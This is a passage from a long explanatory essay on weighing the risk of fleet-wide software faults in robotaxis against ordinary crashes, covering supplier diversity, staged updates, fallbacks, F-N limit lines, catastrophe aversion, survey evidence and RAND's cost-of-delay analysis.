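| Four, β = 0.5 | 400 | 2.5% | About 1 in 200 |

*Based on the worked example, with a quarter of the deaths at risk from each supplier.*

Even if suppliers share only a small fraction of their faults, the largest disaster is tens of thousands of times more likely than it would be if their faults were independent. It is still twenty times less likely than with a single supplier, but most of that benefit is lost if the suppliers share half their faults.

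Nobody could confirm a low β from accident records. Two of four independent suppliers would have faults in the same year only about once in 1,700 years, so a record without such a year would not show that β is low. An inspector would learn more from a list of what the suppliers buy from the same companies.

Dividing the fleet can reduce the expected loss when harm grows faster than the number of failures. In the earlier example of a city with one recovery crew, 100 cars that stall together block the road for a total of about 1,680 hours. If 25 cars stall on each of four separate days, the total is about 430 hours.

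Dividing the fleet among suppliers can also raise the expected loss, because some suppliers are better than others. Suppose the best company's software would cause 200 ordinary deaths a year if it ran the whole fleet, while each of its three rivals' would cause 300. Dividing the fleet equally among the four would cause 275 ordinary deaths a year and raise the expected loss from 400 to 475. Over a century, that is 7,500 more deaths, though the worst fault would kill fewer people. Smaller companies may also have fewer engineers to look for rare faults, which would raise the 1% chance of such a fault.

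### Limits on concentration

A market may not produce four suppliers by itself, so a regulator might limit the share of a city's robotaxis that any one company can run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar concentration in AI generally. A few general-purpose models support services in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all those services. The report adds that separately developed models may share weaknesses.

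A limit on each company's share would fail if the companies bought the same software. If three of the four suppliers in the worked example licensed the same driving program, a fault in it could still kill 15,000 people. The limit would have to apply to the software or service that the cars use in common, and regulators could enforce it only if companies disclosed their own suppliers.

Such limits give little protection against outside shocks. A blackout hits every company's cars at once, and the total number of stalled cars depends on how well each company has prepared. A regulator could test all the fleets in a city against the same simulated blackout, with the companies competing for recovery crews. A strict limit also keeps the safest company from expanding, as the calculation with 75 extra deaths a year illustrates.

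### Releasing updates in stages

A company can limit how many cars a new fault reaches, without changing suppliers, by using a staged release. It sends an update to a small part of the fleet first and checks for problems before sending it to the rest. The faulty CrowdStrike file would have been easy to catch this way because it crashed computers almost immediately.

Rarer faults are much harder to catch. Suppose an update has a defect that causes one crash per 100,000 vehicle-days, and the company tries it on 10,000 cars for a week. The trial covers 70,000 vehicle-days, so the expected number of crashes from the defect is 0.7. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. If the company then sends the update to a million cars, the defect will cause about ten crashes a day. The 10,000-car trial would have to last 30 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one crash from the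 defect.

One crash might not reveal a fault in new software. At Waymo's recent mileage and injury rate, 10,000 cars would have about seven injury crashes a week even without the fault. One more would not stand out, so engineers would have to examine each crash to see whether the new software caused it. They can also compare the updated cars with similar cars still running the old version, and look for signs that are more common than crashes, such as hard braking.

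For a fault that needs an outside trigger, the choice of places matters more than the number of cars. If the trigger happens about once a year in each city, as a large blackout might, a one-week trial in one city has a 2% chance of including it, whether with 100 cars or 10,000. Spreading the same cars over 20 cities with independent blackouts raises the chance to 32%. A trigger that reaches every city at once, such as an error in how the software handles a particular date, could still fall outside the trial.

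Staged release works best against faults that appear soon after an update. It also requires a quick way to stop the release and restore the old version. Airlines restored the old version on most of the affected A320s in 2025.

### Local fallback

Some shared services will fail however carefully companies test them, so each car needs a local fallback, a simpler mode in which it can operate safely using only its own sensors and computers. For example, the car might leave a main road and park. The cars that stopped in Wuhan may have lacked such a fallback.

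In the shock model, a fallback lowers p, the chance that a car fails when the shock arrives. Suppose a network failure cuts off 10,000 cars. If they all stop in the road and cannot restart, ten recovery crews, each taking 20 minutes per car, would need about two weeks of continuous work to clear them. If the fallback gets 98% of the cars safely to the kerb, the crews can clear the remaining 200 in less than seven hours. The fallback would also reduce the kind of surge in requests for remote help that overwhelmed Waymo's staff in San Francisco.

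The fallback is also shared software and may have a fault of its own. A 1% chance that a hidden defect disables it in every car raises the expected number of cars left in the road from 200 to about 300. Such a defect could go unnoticed for years because the fallback rarely runs. Companies can look for such defects by deliberately cutting the connection, first in simulation and then with a few cars on quiet roads.

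Eckhardt and Lee's explanation suggests giving the fallback an easier job. A second program that drives the whole route will probably have trouble with the same smoke or flooded street as the first. A program that only has to find a safe place to stop has fewer hard situations to handle, though it still has to locate the kerb.

### One repair for every car

Shared software also has an advantage that human drivers lack, because one repair can fix every car. The defect in the earlier example causes ten crashes a day in a fleet of a million cars. If engineers find it after 30 days and correct every car that night, it causes about 300 crashes in total.

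Dividing the fleet among suppliers gives up part of this advantage. Suppose engineers need to see three crashes before they recognise a pattern. With one supplier, the defect causes three crashes before a repair begins. If four suppliers' programs have the same defect and the companies don't share crash reports, each company has to see three crashes of its own, for a total of twelve. Each also takes about four times as long to notice the pattern, because it has a quarter of the cars. If the companies share their reports promptly, the total could fall back to about three.

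The advantage is smaller if the repair doesn't work, and Waymo's cars have repeated some mistakes after an update. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which is a reason to release it in stages, but the old defect continues to do harm in the meantime. If the old defect causes ten crashes a day, a week's trial allows about 70 crashes that an immediate full release could have prevented. Suppose a bad repair would cause 10,000 crashes and the trial has a 50% chance of catching it. The trial then prevents more crashes than it allows only if more than about one repair in 70 is bad.

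A company can often avoid this choice by restricting its cars first. Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on the closed-lane problem, which removed that danger from the whole fleet before new driving software was ready. The restriction made passengers' journeys slower but gave engineers time to test the repair.

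## Should one accident with many deaths count for more than many accidents with one?

Dividing the fleet in the worked example among four independent suppliers leaves its expected loss at 400 deaths a year, but the worst fault at any one supplier kills 5,000 people instead of 20,000. Someone who thinks one very large accident is worse than the same number of deaths spread across smaller ones would see a considerable benefit in this, while someone who counts only expected deaths would see none.

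### The case for counting every death equally

On the neutral view, two risks with the same expected number of deaths are equally bad. A one-in-100 chance of 20,000 deaths is as bad as 200 people dying one at a time. The view is usually based on utilitarianism, the theory that a society should maximise the total wellbeing of its members. If each death reduces that total by the same amount however many other people die that day, how deaths are grouped makes no difference. The view also makes sense for each person at risk, whose own chance of dying is the same either way.

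*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) points out that standard cost-benefit analysis is also neutral, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum of money. The US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million per death at the time.

Giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 50 separate deaths a year. The second would remove a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 25,000 people, which is 25 expected deaths a year. A regulator who gave deaths in large accidents more than twice the ordinary weight would choose the second programme, and on average 25 more people would die each year than under the first.

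The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the neutral view with a more extreme case, which Rheinberger and Treich quote. One hazard is certain to kill 200 people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. All three have an expected loss of 200 deaths. Sunstein would give the third priority, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. A defender of neutrality can agree, because a country that lost so many people would probably collapse, and the survivors' suffering would also count.

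Smaller examples support both answers. The American president and vice-president fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. If they take one aircraft each, one of them will die and three will be bereaved. If they fly together, they have a 75% chance of all living and a 25% chance of all dying. Each person's risk is 25% in both cases, and Schelling thought they should fly together. The two examples differ in how the deaths would affect the people left behind.

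### Harms beyond the deaths themselves

Most reasons for giving extra weight to large accidents also concern further harm. Ambulances and hospital beds can run out. People may stop trusting the technology or the officials who approved it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator under "societal concern" in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites.

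An accident can also destroy a community. If 200 people die in one village, its school and shops may close, which would not happen if the same number of deaths were spread across a country. Some damage is irreversible, and the 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* asks whether a hazard could make an area uninhabitable for a long time or affect future generations.

Some of these reasons apply more strongly than others to a national fleet of cars. In a country of 300 million people, 20,000 deaths would be one person in 15,000, so few communities would lose a large share of their members. The roads would still be usable the next day. Overloaded hospitals and lost trust would be more serious problems.

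An analyst can add such harms to the loss without changing the value of a death. Deaths caused by overloaded hospitals should already be counted in the 20,000. Even if public distrust then kept the fleet off the road for ten years, the roughly 8,000 extra deaths would raise the expected loss only from 400 to about 480 a year.

A preference about how deaths are grouped is separate from concern about a large accident's further harms, such as overwhelmed hospitals and lost trust, because it would remain even if those harms didn't occur. The two are easy to confuse, and an analyst who adds those harms to the loss and then applies a weight meant to cover them will count them twice.

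The number of deaths is also a poor guide to the wider harm. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that there was too little justification for modelling that harm with any function of the death toll, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The Wuhan stoppage is not known to have killed anyone, but it led to a national freeze on new permits. A coach crash that kills 30 people may change very little if its cause is already familiar. A fleet-wide fault is an unusually strong signal because the cars that have not yet failed may have the same defect.

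### F-N curves and national limits

Engineers began setting limits on large accidents without settling how much worse they are than small ones. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed graphing a reactor's possible accidents by frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine released. A line across the graph separated tolerable from intolerable accidents, and the larger the release, the rarer an accident had to be to be tolerable. Later analysts plotted deaths instead of iodine.

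An F-N curve gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the value by ten. The curve never rises as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. An accident that kills three people counts once each at N = 1, 2 and 3, so adding up F over all values of N gives the expected deaths per year.

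Regulators compare the curve with a limit line, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch engineering textbook, writes as

F(N) ≤ C / N^α.

C sets the height of the line and α (alpha) sets its steepness. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is then the same at every point on the line. If α is 2, the larger accident must be a hundred times as rare.

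Britain and the Netherlands chose different slopes. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident at an industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. HSE's guidance for chemical sites extended this single point into a line with a slope of 1. Dutch authorities have used a slope of 2 for industrial sites, starting from one accident in 100,000 years that kills ten or more. The Dutch figure is a guide value that local authorities may exceed if they can justify it.

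| Accident kills at least | British limit, slope 1 | Dutch guide value, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 50 people | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 100 people | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 billion years |

Regulators elsewhere also use limit lines, including for dams in the United States and Canada and for chemical sites in Hong Kong, according to the TU Delft textbook, which attributes the steeper lines to public aversion to accidents with many deaths. By contrast, in guidance since withdrawn, HSE said research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. HSE's policy at the time was also not to force a site to reduce a risk that was only societal.

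In the worked example, suppose that every ordinary fatal crash kills one person. The human drivers' curve starts at 1,000 a year for N = 1 and falls to zero at N = 2. The fleet's curve starts at 200 a year, drops to 0.01 at N = 2 and stays flat until it ends at N = 20,000. The fleet is better at N = 1 and worse everywhere else. On logarithmic axes the flat stretch takes up most of the graph, although it accounts for only half of the fleet's expected deaths.

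The British limit would permit an accident with 20,000 deaths once in two million years. The fleet's fault occurs once a century, which is 20,000 times as often. Human drivers exceed the limit by a factor of 100,000, since it permits one fatal accident a century and they have 1,000 a year. HSE wrote the limit for a single industrial site, and no country's road traffic could meet it.

An analyst who draws an F-N curve for a fleet must also decide what counts as one accident. The 20,000 people would die in thousands of separate cars. If each crash were counted separately, the graph would show the fault as a year with an enormous number of small accidents, rather than as one large accident on the right. Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe as a "bunching of fatalities" and leave open whether the deaths share a cause, a place or a time. A common cause is the natural choice for limiting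 shared faults, but it would also count the two 737 MAX crashes, 132 days apart, as one accident with 346 deaths.

### Why limit lines can give inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. They first complained that the verdict depends only on where the curve is highest relative to the line. If accidents killing N or more people may happen at most 1/N times a year, a system that kills ten people once in ten years just meets the limit, with an expected loss of one death a year. A system whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths also just meets it, though its expected loss is about 7.5 deaths a year. A system that kills 100 people once in 90 years fails, though its expected loss is only 1.1 deaths a year.

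The fleet in the worked example has the same problem. Its highest value of F × N is 200, which it reaches at both one death (200 × 1) and 20,000 deaths (0.01 × 20,000). The human drivers' highest value is 1,000, so with a slope of 1 the fleet looks five times as good. But removing the fault altogether would not improve the fleet's score, because the ordinary crashes alone would keep it at 200. With a slope of 2, the fleet looks 4,000 times as bad as the drivers, and removing the fault would be almost the only thing that mattered.

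Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious objection to FN-criterion lines, which limit how often accidents with N or more deaths may happen. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate it with two systems, each allowed at most 1/N such accidents a year. One kills ten people once in ten years and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years, so both are exactly at the limit. Together they should be exactly at the combined limit of 2/N. But together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill ten or more people, which is only 55% of the combined limit of 0.2. For accidents that kill 100 or more, they reach 50% of the limit.

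If both systems had accidents 50% more often, each would fail its own test, but the two together would pass, at about 83% of the combined limit. A regulator who set a limit for each robotaxi company and used the sum as the city's limit could therefore reject every company but approve their combined traffic.

Evans and Verlander propose instead giving each accident a harm score and minimising the expected total. The scores of two systems can then be added, so the total is the same however an analyst divides up the systems. A regulator can also give large accidents extra weight, as long as someone can specify how much.

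### Fairness can make large accidents more likely

Avoiding large accidents can conflict with sharing risk fairly, which makes it harder to choose a weight. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that the two goals are incompatible as general rules. Suppose a hazard threatens two people and will kill one on average. In one arrangement, a particular person is certain to die and the other is safe. In another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Many people would call the second fairer, but it introduces a 25% chance that both die.

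Let h(n) be the harm done by n deaths, with no harm from zero deaths. The fairer arrangement is better only if

½h(1) + ¼h(2) < h(1), which means h(2) < 2h(1).

The second death must therefore add less harm than the first. Someone averse to catastrophe believes that it adds more.

Rheinberger and Treich note that the theorem assumes each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, which is not the case when a fault affects a whole fleet. The conflict also arises only when a policy moves risk from one person to another. Dividing a fleet among equally safe suppliers makes the largest accident smaller without changing anyone's chance of dying, so it is no less fair. A staged release is harder to defend on these grounds, because people in the first city to get an update bear more of the risk.

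Ethical theories based only on each person's chances beforehand are always neutral about grouping. Theories that take the outcome into account can favour either one large accident or many small ones. A planner who dislikes inequality between the living and the dead would, like Schelling's family, prefer that two people both live or both die. Rheinberger and Treich also note that if a theory isn't neutral about grouping, the value of a policy may depend on what happens to people the policy doesn't affect, which many scholars consider a defect.

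### What people choose in surveys

Most surveys have found that people are not averse to large accidents. If they were, that might be a democratic reason for a steep limit line. Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results published between 1981 and 2012. In 13 of them, people preferred the option with a greater chance of many deaths together, when the expected number of deaths was the same or nearly so. Three found aversion to large accidents and three were mixed.

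Some of the clearest evidence comes from 1995, when Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the opposite. When asked to choose how to spend a safety budget, 23% wanted to prevent large accidents. Slovic and his colleagues had earlier given several hundred students a similar choice. More than 70% preferred to reduce accidents that kill one person rather than accidents that kill 300, even though action on the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

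Officials may weigh large accidents differently from the public. Carlsson and colleagues surveyed Swedes about traffic safety in 2012 and found that the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death. Among public administrators, about 40% chose to prevent the small accidents, about 40% chose the large ones, and the rest had no preference. A 1991 survey of 22 senior French administrators found strong aversion to catastrophe, but they may have answered with their responsibility for local safety in mind.

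The other two results that support aversion are also open to question. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent one-in-100 risk of death for each member. The second option carries about a 26% chance of two or more deaths, and 100 of the respondents chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later asked 53 people a similar question, 42 chose the independent risks. The other result, from Itaoka and colleagues (2006), concerned nuclear accidents, which people dread more than most hazards.

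Fairness probably explains some of the apparent indifference to catastrophe. Keller and Sarin also asked people to distribute a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving the northerners a double dose would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. Both options had ten expected deaths, but equal doses made very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely. All but one of the 53 people chose equal doses, and they also considered that option fairer. Their choice is much better evidence of a concern for fairness than of whether they would mind a larger accident if fairness were not involved.

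Wording can also change which option people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes for 600 patients, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. The certain outcome was chosen by 72% of people when the question described lives saved, but by only 22% when it described deaths. When Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 with wording that mentioned both survivors and deaths, 43% chose the certain outcome.

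All of these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Participants in one of Rheinberger's surveys said they would blame a planner for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as chance. They might be less forgiving of a software fault that a company had installed in every car. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about how people would react to a robotaxi disaster, but they undermine the claim that the public generally wants large accidents to count for more.

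### How much weight would reverse the ranking?

A common way to weight large accidents is to score an accident with n deaths as n^k. An exponent k of 1 is neutral, and a higher one makes each death count for more when others die in the same accident. The fleet's score in the worked example is

200 + 0.01 × 20,000^k,

while the human drivers still score 1,000 for any k, because each of their accidents kills one person. The two are equal when 20,000^k = 80,000, which gives

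k = ln 80,000 / ln 20,000 ≈ 1.14.

| Exponent k | Weight of each death in the fault | Fleet's score | Human drivers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.2 | 241 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 738 | 1,000 |
| 1.14 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 1,650 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 141 | About 28,500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | About 4 million | 1,000 |

*An ordinary death has a weight of 1.*

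The 0.84 in the first row is Rheinberger's estimate from a 2010 survey about road accidents. At that exponent, a crash that kills six people is about as bad as 4.5 crashes that kill one. The survey covered one to six deaths a year, so applying the estimate to 20,000 extrapolates far beyond that range.

It is hard to justify any particular exponent. If a crash's score is its number of deaths raised to the exponent, a crash that kills two people scores 2.14 with an exponent of 1.1 and 2.30 with 1.2. Hardly anyone could say which score better describes their values, and the difference would hardly matter in ordinary crashes. But for an accident that kills 20,000 people, the fleet comes out ahead with 1.1 and human drivers come out ahead with 1.2. A regulator who adopted 1.2 would keep the drivers and accept 600 more expected deaths a year, or 60,000 over a century.

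A regulator can still use the formula by working backward from the ranking. The ranking reverses when a death in the disaster counts for more than four ordinary deaths, so the regulator can ask people whether they would give it that much weight, instead of asking them for an exponent. People can discuss a factor of four, and anyone who accepts it should be able to name a harm that justifies it and that the analyst has not already counted.

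### Judging by the worst years

Some methods account for how bad a year could be without placing a special value on a death. Rheinberger and Treich describe one in which the analyst multiplies the standard deviation by a number greater than 1 and adds the result to the expected loss. The standard deviation of yearly deaths is about 1,990 for the fleet and about 32 for human drivers, if the drivers' crashes are independent. Even a multiplier of 1 would give the fleet a score of 2,390 and the drivers 1,032, so any permitted multiplier would lead to rejecting the fleet.

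Expected shortfall, a measure banks use for investment losses, is easier to interpret. It is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years. For the fleet, those are the years with the fault, and they average about 20,200 deaths. For human drivers, the worst 1% of years average about 1,080 deaths, only slightly more than usual.

The comparison depends heavily on how many years count as the worst:

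| Share of years included | Fleet, average deaths | Human drivers, average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 20,200 | 1,080 |
| Worst 5% | 4,220 | 1,070 |
| Worst 10% | 2,220 | 1,060 |
| Worst 25% | 1,020 | 1,040 |
| All years | 400 | 1,000 |

*Ordinary deaths vary from year to year as independent events would.*

The fleet does better once the average includes about the worst quarter of years. Facts about cars can't determine the right share of years to include. A government that could not survive a year with 20,000 road deaths might reasonably look only at the worst 1% of years, but one that could survive it would need a reason to disregard the other 99%.

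Most of the benefit comes in those other years. If the fleet caused 900 ordinary deaths a year instead of 200, its shortfall for the worst 1% of years would rise by about 3%, to 20,900, while 700 more people died every year. The measure also barely changes with the yearly chance of the fault once that chance exceeds 1%. At 5%, the worst 1% of years would still average about 20,200 deaths, though the expected loss would have tripled to 1,200. At 0.5%, the shortfall would roughly halve, to about 10,200, so an analyst still needs a good estimate of that chance.

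Expected shortfall also doesn't depend on how the deaths are grouped within a year. A year in which 20,000 crashes killed one person each would get the same score as a year in which 20,000 people died in one afternoon.

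## How can both kinds of risk be weighed in one decision?

Regulators have no widely accepted standard for combining a count of ordinary crashes with the chance of a fleet-wide fault. The procedure below brings together methods from nuclear engineering, statistics and risk analysis, and no regulator has adopted it in this form.

1. List everything that many vehicles share.
2. Estimate the ordinary losses and the fleet-wide losses separately.
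3. Set an upper limit on the harm from each fleet-wide fault.
4. Calculate the break-even probability.
5. Compare it with the evidence about how likely the fault is.
6. Report the expected loss beside a measure of the worst years.
7. Change each assumption in turn to see which could reverse the ranking.

### The procedure applied to the worked example

In the worked example, the fleet's list would include the driving software and its updates, the maps, the cloud service, the remote staff, the parts suppliers, and each city's power and mobile networks. For each item, the analyst notes how many cars depend on it and what those cars would do if it failed or sent them wrong information. The list should also cover the suppliers' own suppliers, because two map companies may rent the same data centre.

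The second step gives 200 ordinary deaths a year and a 1% yearly chance of a fault that kills 20,000. The analyst has to avoid counting a fault twice, because deaths from a repeating fault, such as driving into closed lanes, may already be among the 200.

A rough calculation suggests that the worked example's figure of 20,000 deaths from a fault is pessimistic, even for a fleet of nearly two million cars. The human drivers in the example cover about 91 billion miles a year. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 50,000 miles a year, so about 1.8 million of them could replace those drivers. If half are moving when a faulty update takes effect, 900,000 cars could crash. The United States has about 183 police-reported crashes for every road death, so if all of those cars had an average crash, about 4,900 people would die. To kill 20,000, the crashes would have to be four times as deadly as usual, which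 could happen if most of the cars were on freeways.

The break-even probability is 4% a year for a fault that kills 20,000 people and about 16% for one that kills 4,900 (800 / 4,900).

A clean record provides little evidence for the fifth step, so most of the evidence has to come from tests and design analysis. The analyst can divide the 4% allowance among the shared items. With eight items, the risk from each would have to average less than 0.5% a year. The 300 varied tests in the earlier mobile-network example would support an upper limit of about 0.1% a year for that item, a fortieth of the allowance. The analyst also has to reserve part of the allowance for faults that nobody has thought of, and how much to reserve is a matter of judgement.

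The report to the decision-maker would give both the expected loss and the expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. The fleet's expected loss is 400 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 for human drivers, but its expected shortfall is 20,200 deaths, compared with 1,080.

The last step is to find how far each assumption would have to move before the fleet and the human drivers had equal expected losses:

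| Assumption | Worked example | Value that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the fault | 1% | 4% |
| Deaths if the fault occurs | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Ordinary deaths a year from the fleet | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths a year from human drivers | 1,000 | 400 |

*Each row changes one assumption and leaves the other three alone.*

If the fleet caused 800 ordinary deaths a year, anyone could see it within months. A toll of 80,000 would require far deadlier crashes than the rough calculation suggests. The yearly chance is the weakest of the four assumptions, because it could be several times too low without anyone noticing. Smaller errors can also combine to make the two expected losses equal, as they would with a 2% chance of a fault that kills 40,000 people.

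Human driving can improve too, as the last row shows. Automatic emergency braking and stricter enforcement of drink-driving laws would save lives without an automated fleet, but they would have to prevent 60% of the deaths under human driving to match one.

### What a year's delay costs

If q is the yearly chance of the fault, keeping human drivers for one more year costs

1,000 − (200 + 20,000q) = 800 − 20,000q expected lives.

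On average, a year's delay loses 600 lives at a 1% chance, loses none at 4%, and saves 200 at 5%. At a 1% chance, the delay loses 800 lives in 99 years out of 100 and saves 19,200 in the remaining year.

Delay can be worthwhile if it gives engineers time to learn something. The expert who thinks the chance is either 0.1% or 10%, and considers the lower figure ten times as plausible, has an average estimate of 1%, so a year's delay would again mean 600 more expected deaths. Suppose a year-long investigation would reveal the true figure. If it were 10%, the regulator would keep the human drivers and save 1,200 expected lives a year. The expert gives that case a probability of one in 11, so the investigation would save about 109 lives a year on average and take five and a half years to offset the deaths from the delay.

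If the engineers can investigate while the cars are in service, the regulator gets the same information without losing the 600 lives. Delay is therefore easier to defend if the investigation has to come first, or if the regulator could not realistically withdraw the fleet later.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, gives the best-known estimate for real roads. It compares a policy that allows automated cars to be sold when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions tested, and in the long term under all of them, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

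RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

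The difference of 520,000 lives comes mainly from the 20 extra years on the road, but it also depends on the assumption that cars improve as they drive more miles. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work, which passed peer review.

The starting point of 10% now looks too low for some companies. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets it serves. For a company with that record, the case for waiting has to be based on risks other than everyday crashes, such as driving in snow or on freeways, or faults shared across the fleet.

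*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) does not treat fleet-wide faults separately. The assumptions a user has to supply include the growth of traffic, the spread of automated cars, the safety of automated and human-driven cars over time, and how far automated cars can be upgraded after sale, but not the chance that many cars fail together. A user could add the expected deaths from such a fault to the automated cars' average death rate, but the results would still look like a smooth trend and would not show the sharp rise in deaths in the year of the fault.

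Deaths from faults would probably not reverse the result of RAND's comparison by themselves. To cancel the advantage of 520,000 lives, faults during the 20 extra years would have to kill 26,000 people a year on average. If a fault had a 1% chance of occurring each year, each one would have to kill 2.6 million people. This check is rough because the early fleet would also be larger, and so more exposed, for some years after 2040.

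Public reaction could matter more. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. Suppose that a disaster soon after launch ended automated driving for good, and that waiting until 2040 would have removed this danger. Launching early would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a disaster exceeded 47% (1 − 580,000 / 1,100,000). If automated driving instead resumed in 2040, the country would be roughly where waiting would have left it, apart from the people killed in the disaster. Kalra concluded that the right policy probably lies between releasing the cars when they are slightly better than the average human driver and waiting until they are nearly perfect.

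### When gradual expansion is better

A partial fleet can be better than both a full fleet and no fleet only if the harm grows faster than the fleet, or if the company learns something from operating on a small scale. If a fleet half the size brings half the benefit and its fault kills half as many people, the expected loss changes linearly with fleet size. In the worked example, the best choice is then the full fleet if the chance of the fault is below 4%, and no fleet if it is higher.

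Harm can grow faster because a larger disaster overwhelms hospitals and recovery crews. Suppose that doubling the fleet quadruples the deaths from a fault, with 20,000 still the toll at full size. If s is the share of human driving that the fleet replaces, the expected loss is

1,000 − 800s + 20,000qs².

| Yearly chance of the fault | No fleet | Half-size fleet | Full fleet | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
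| 1% | 1,000 | 650 | 400 | 100% |
| 4% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 8% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 25% |

*Expected deaths a year, including those caused by the remaining human drivers.*

With these assumptions, a partial fleet is best whenever the chance is above 2%. At 4%, where the full fleet and the human drivers tie, a half-size fleet saves 200 lives a year compared with either.

Suppose again that harm grows in proportion to the fleet, and that the fault's yearly chance starts at 6%. Engineers can reduce it to 1% within two years, but only with experience from cars on the road. Over those two years, expected deaths are 2,800 with full deployment, 2,080 with a fleet a tenth the size, and 2,000 with no fleet. After that, either fleet can run at full size with 400 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,000 in a country that refused. The small fleet leads to 80 more expected deaths than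 refusal over the first two years, but offsets them about seven weeks into the third. It also leads to 720 fewer expected deaths than immediate full deployment.

The condition for moving to the next stage should be something engineers can check in months, because a clean record takes too long to build. Ruling out a 4% chance would take 73 years, and if the true chance was 1%, holding the fleet to a tenth of its full size for that long would lead to about 39,000 more expected deaths. Better conditions would be that the cars park safely when engineers cut their connection, or that the company can stop a staged release and restore the old software within minutes.

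Some faults also appear only at scale. Waymo's practice of sending doubtful cases to a person worked while the fleet was small but failed in the San Francisco blackout. A company should therefore simulate a fleet of 10,000 cars in its tests before it grows from 1,000 cars to that size.

### Is a lower average risk enough?

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that regulators license automated cars only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and the German car industry has since adopted "positive risk balance" as its main goal. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that a positive risk balance is necessary but argue that it is not sufficient.

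They also want a company to meet industry safety standards, drive without negligence, avoid moving risk onto vulnerable people, keep each specific behaviour acceptably safe, and address ethical concerns. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. The public might still reject the cars despite the large improvement in the average.

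Koopman and Widen's argument is partly statistical. By the measure they used, American drivers had one death every 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies at the time claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. With so few miles, a company could only predict deaths from its minor crashes, and they point out that such a prediction could fail if a defective update caused a cluster of severe crashes before anyone could withdraw it. Waymo's 271.3 million miles have since made the comparison of injuries much stronger, but they don't rule out such a cluster after a future update.

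Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". If automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, a person driving the same car might be safer than the computer. This is a good reason to compare a fleet with the best realistic alternative as well as with today's traffic. Swiss Re's comparison with recent human-driven models suggests a risk subsidy does not explain most of Waymo's advantage.

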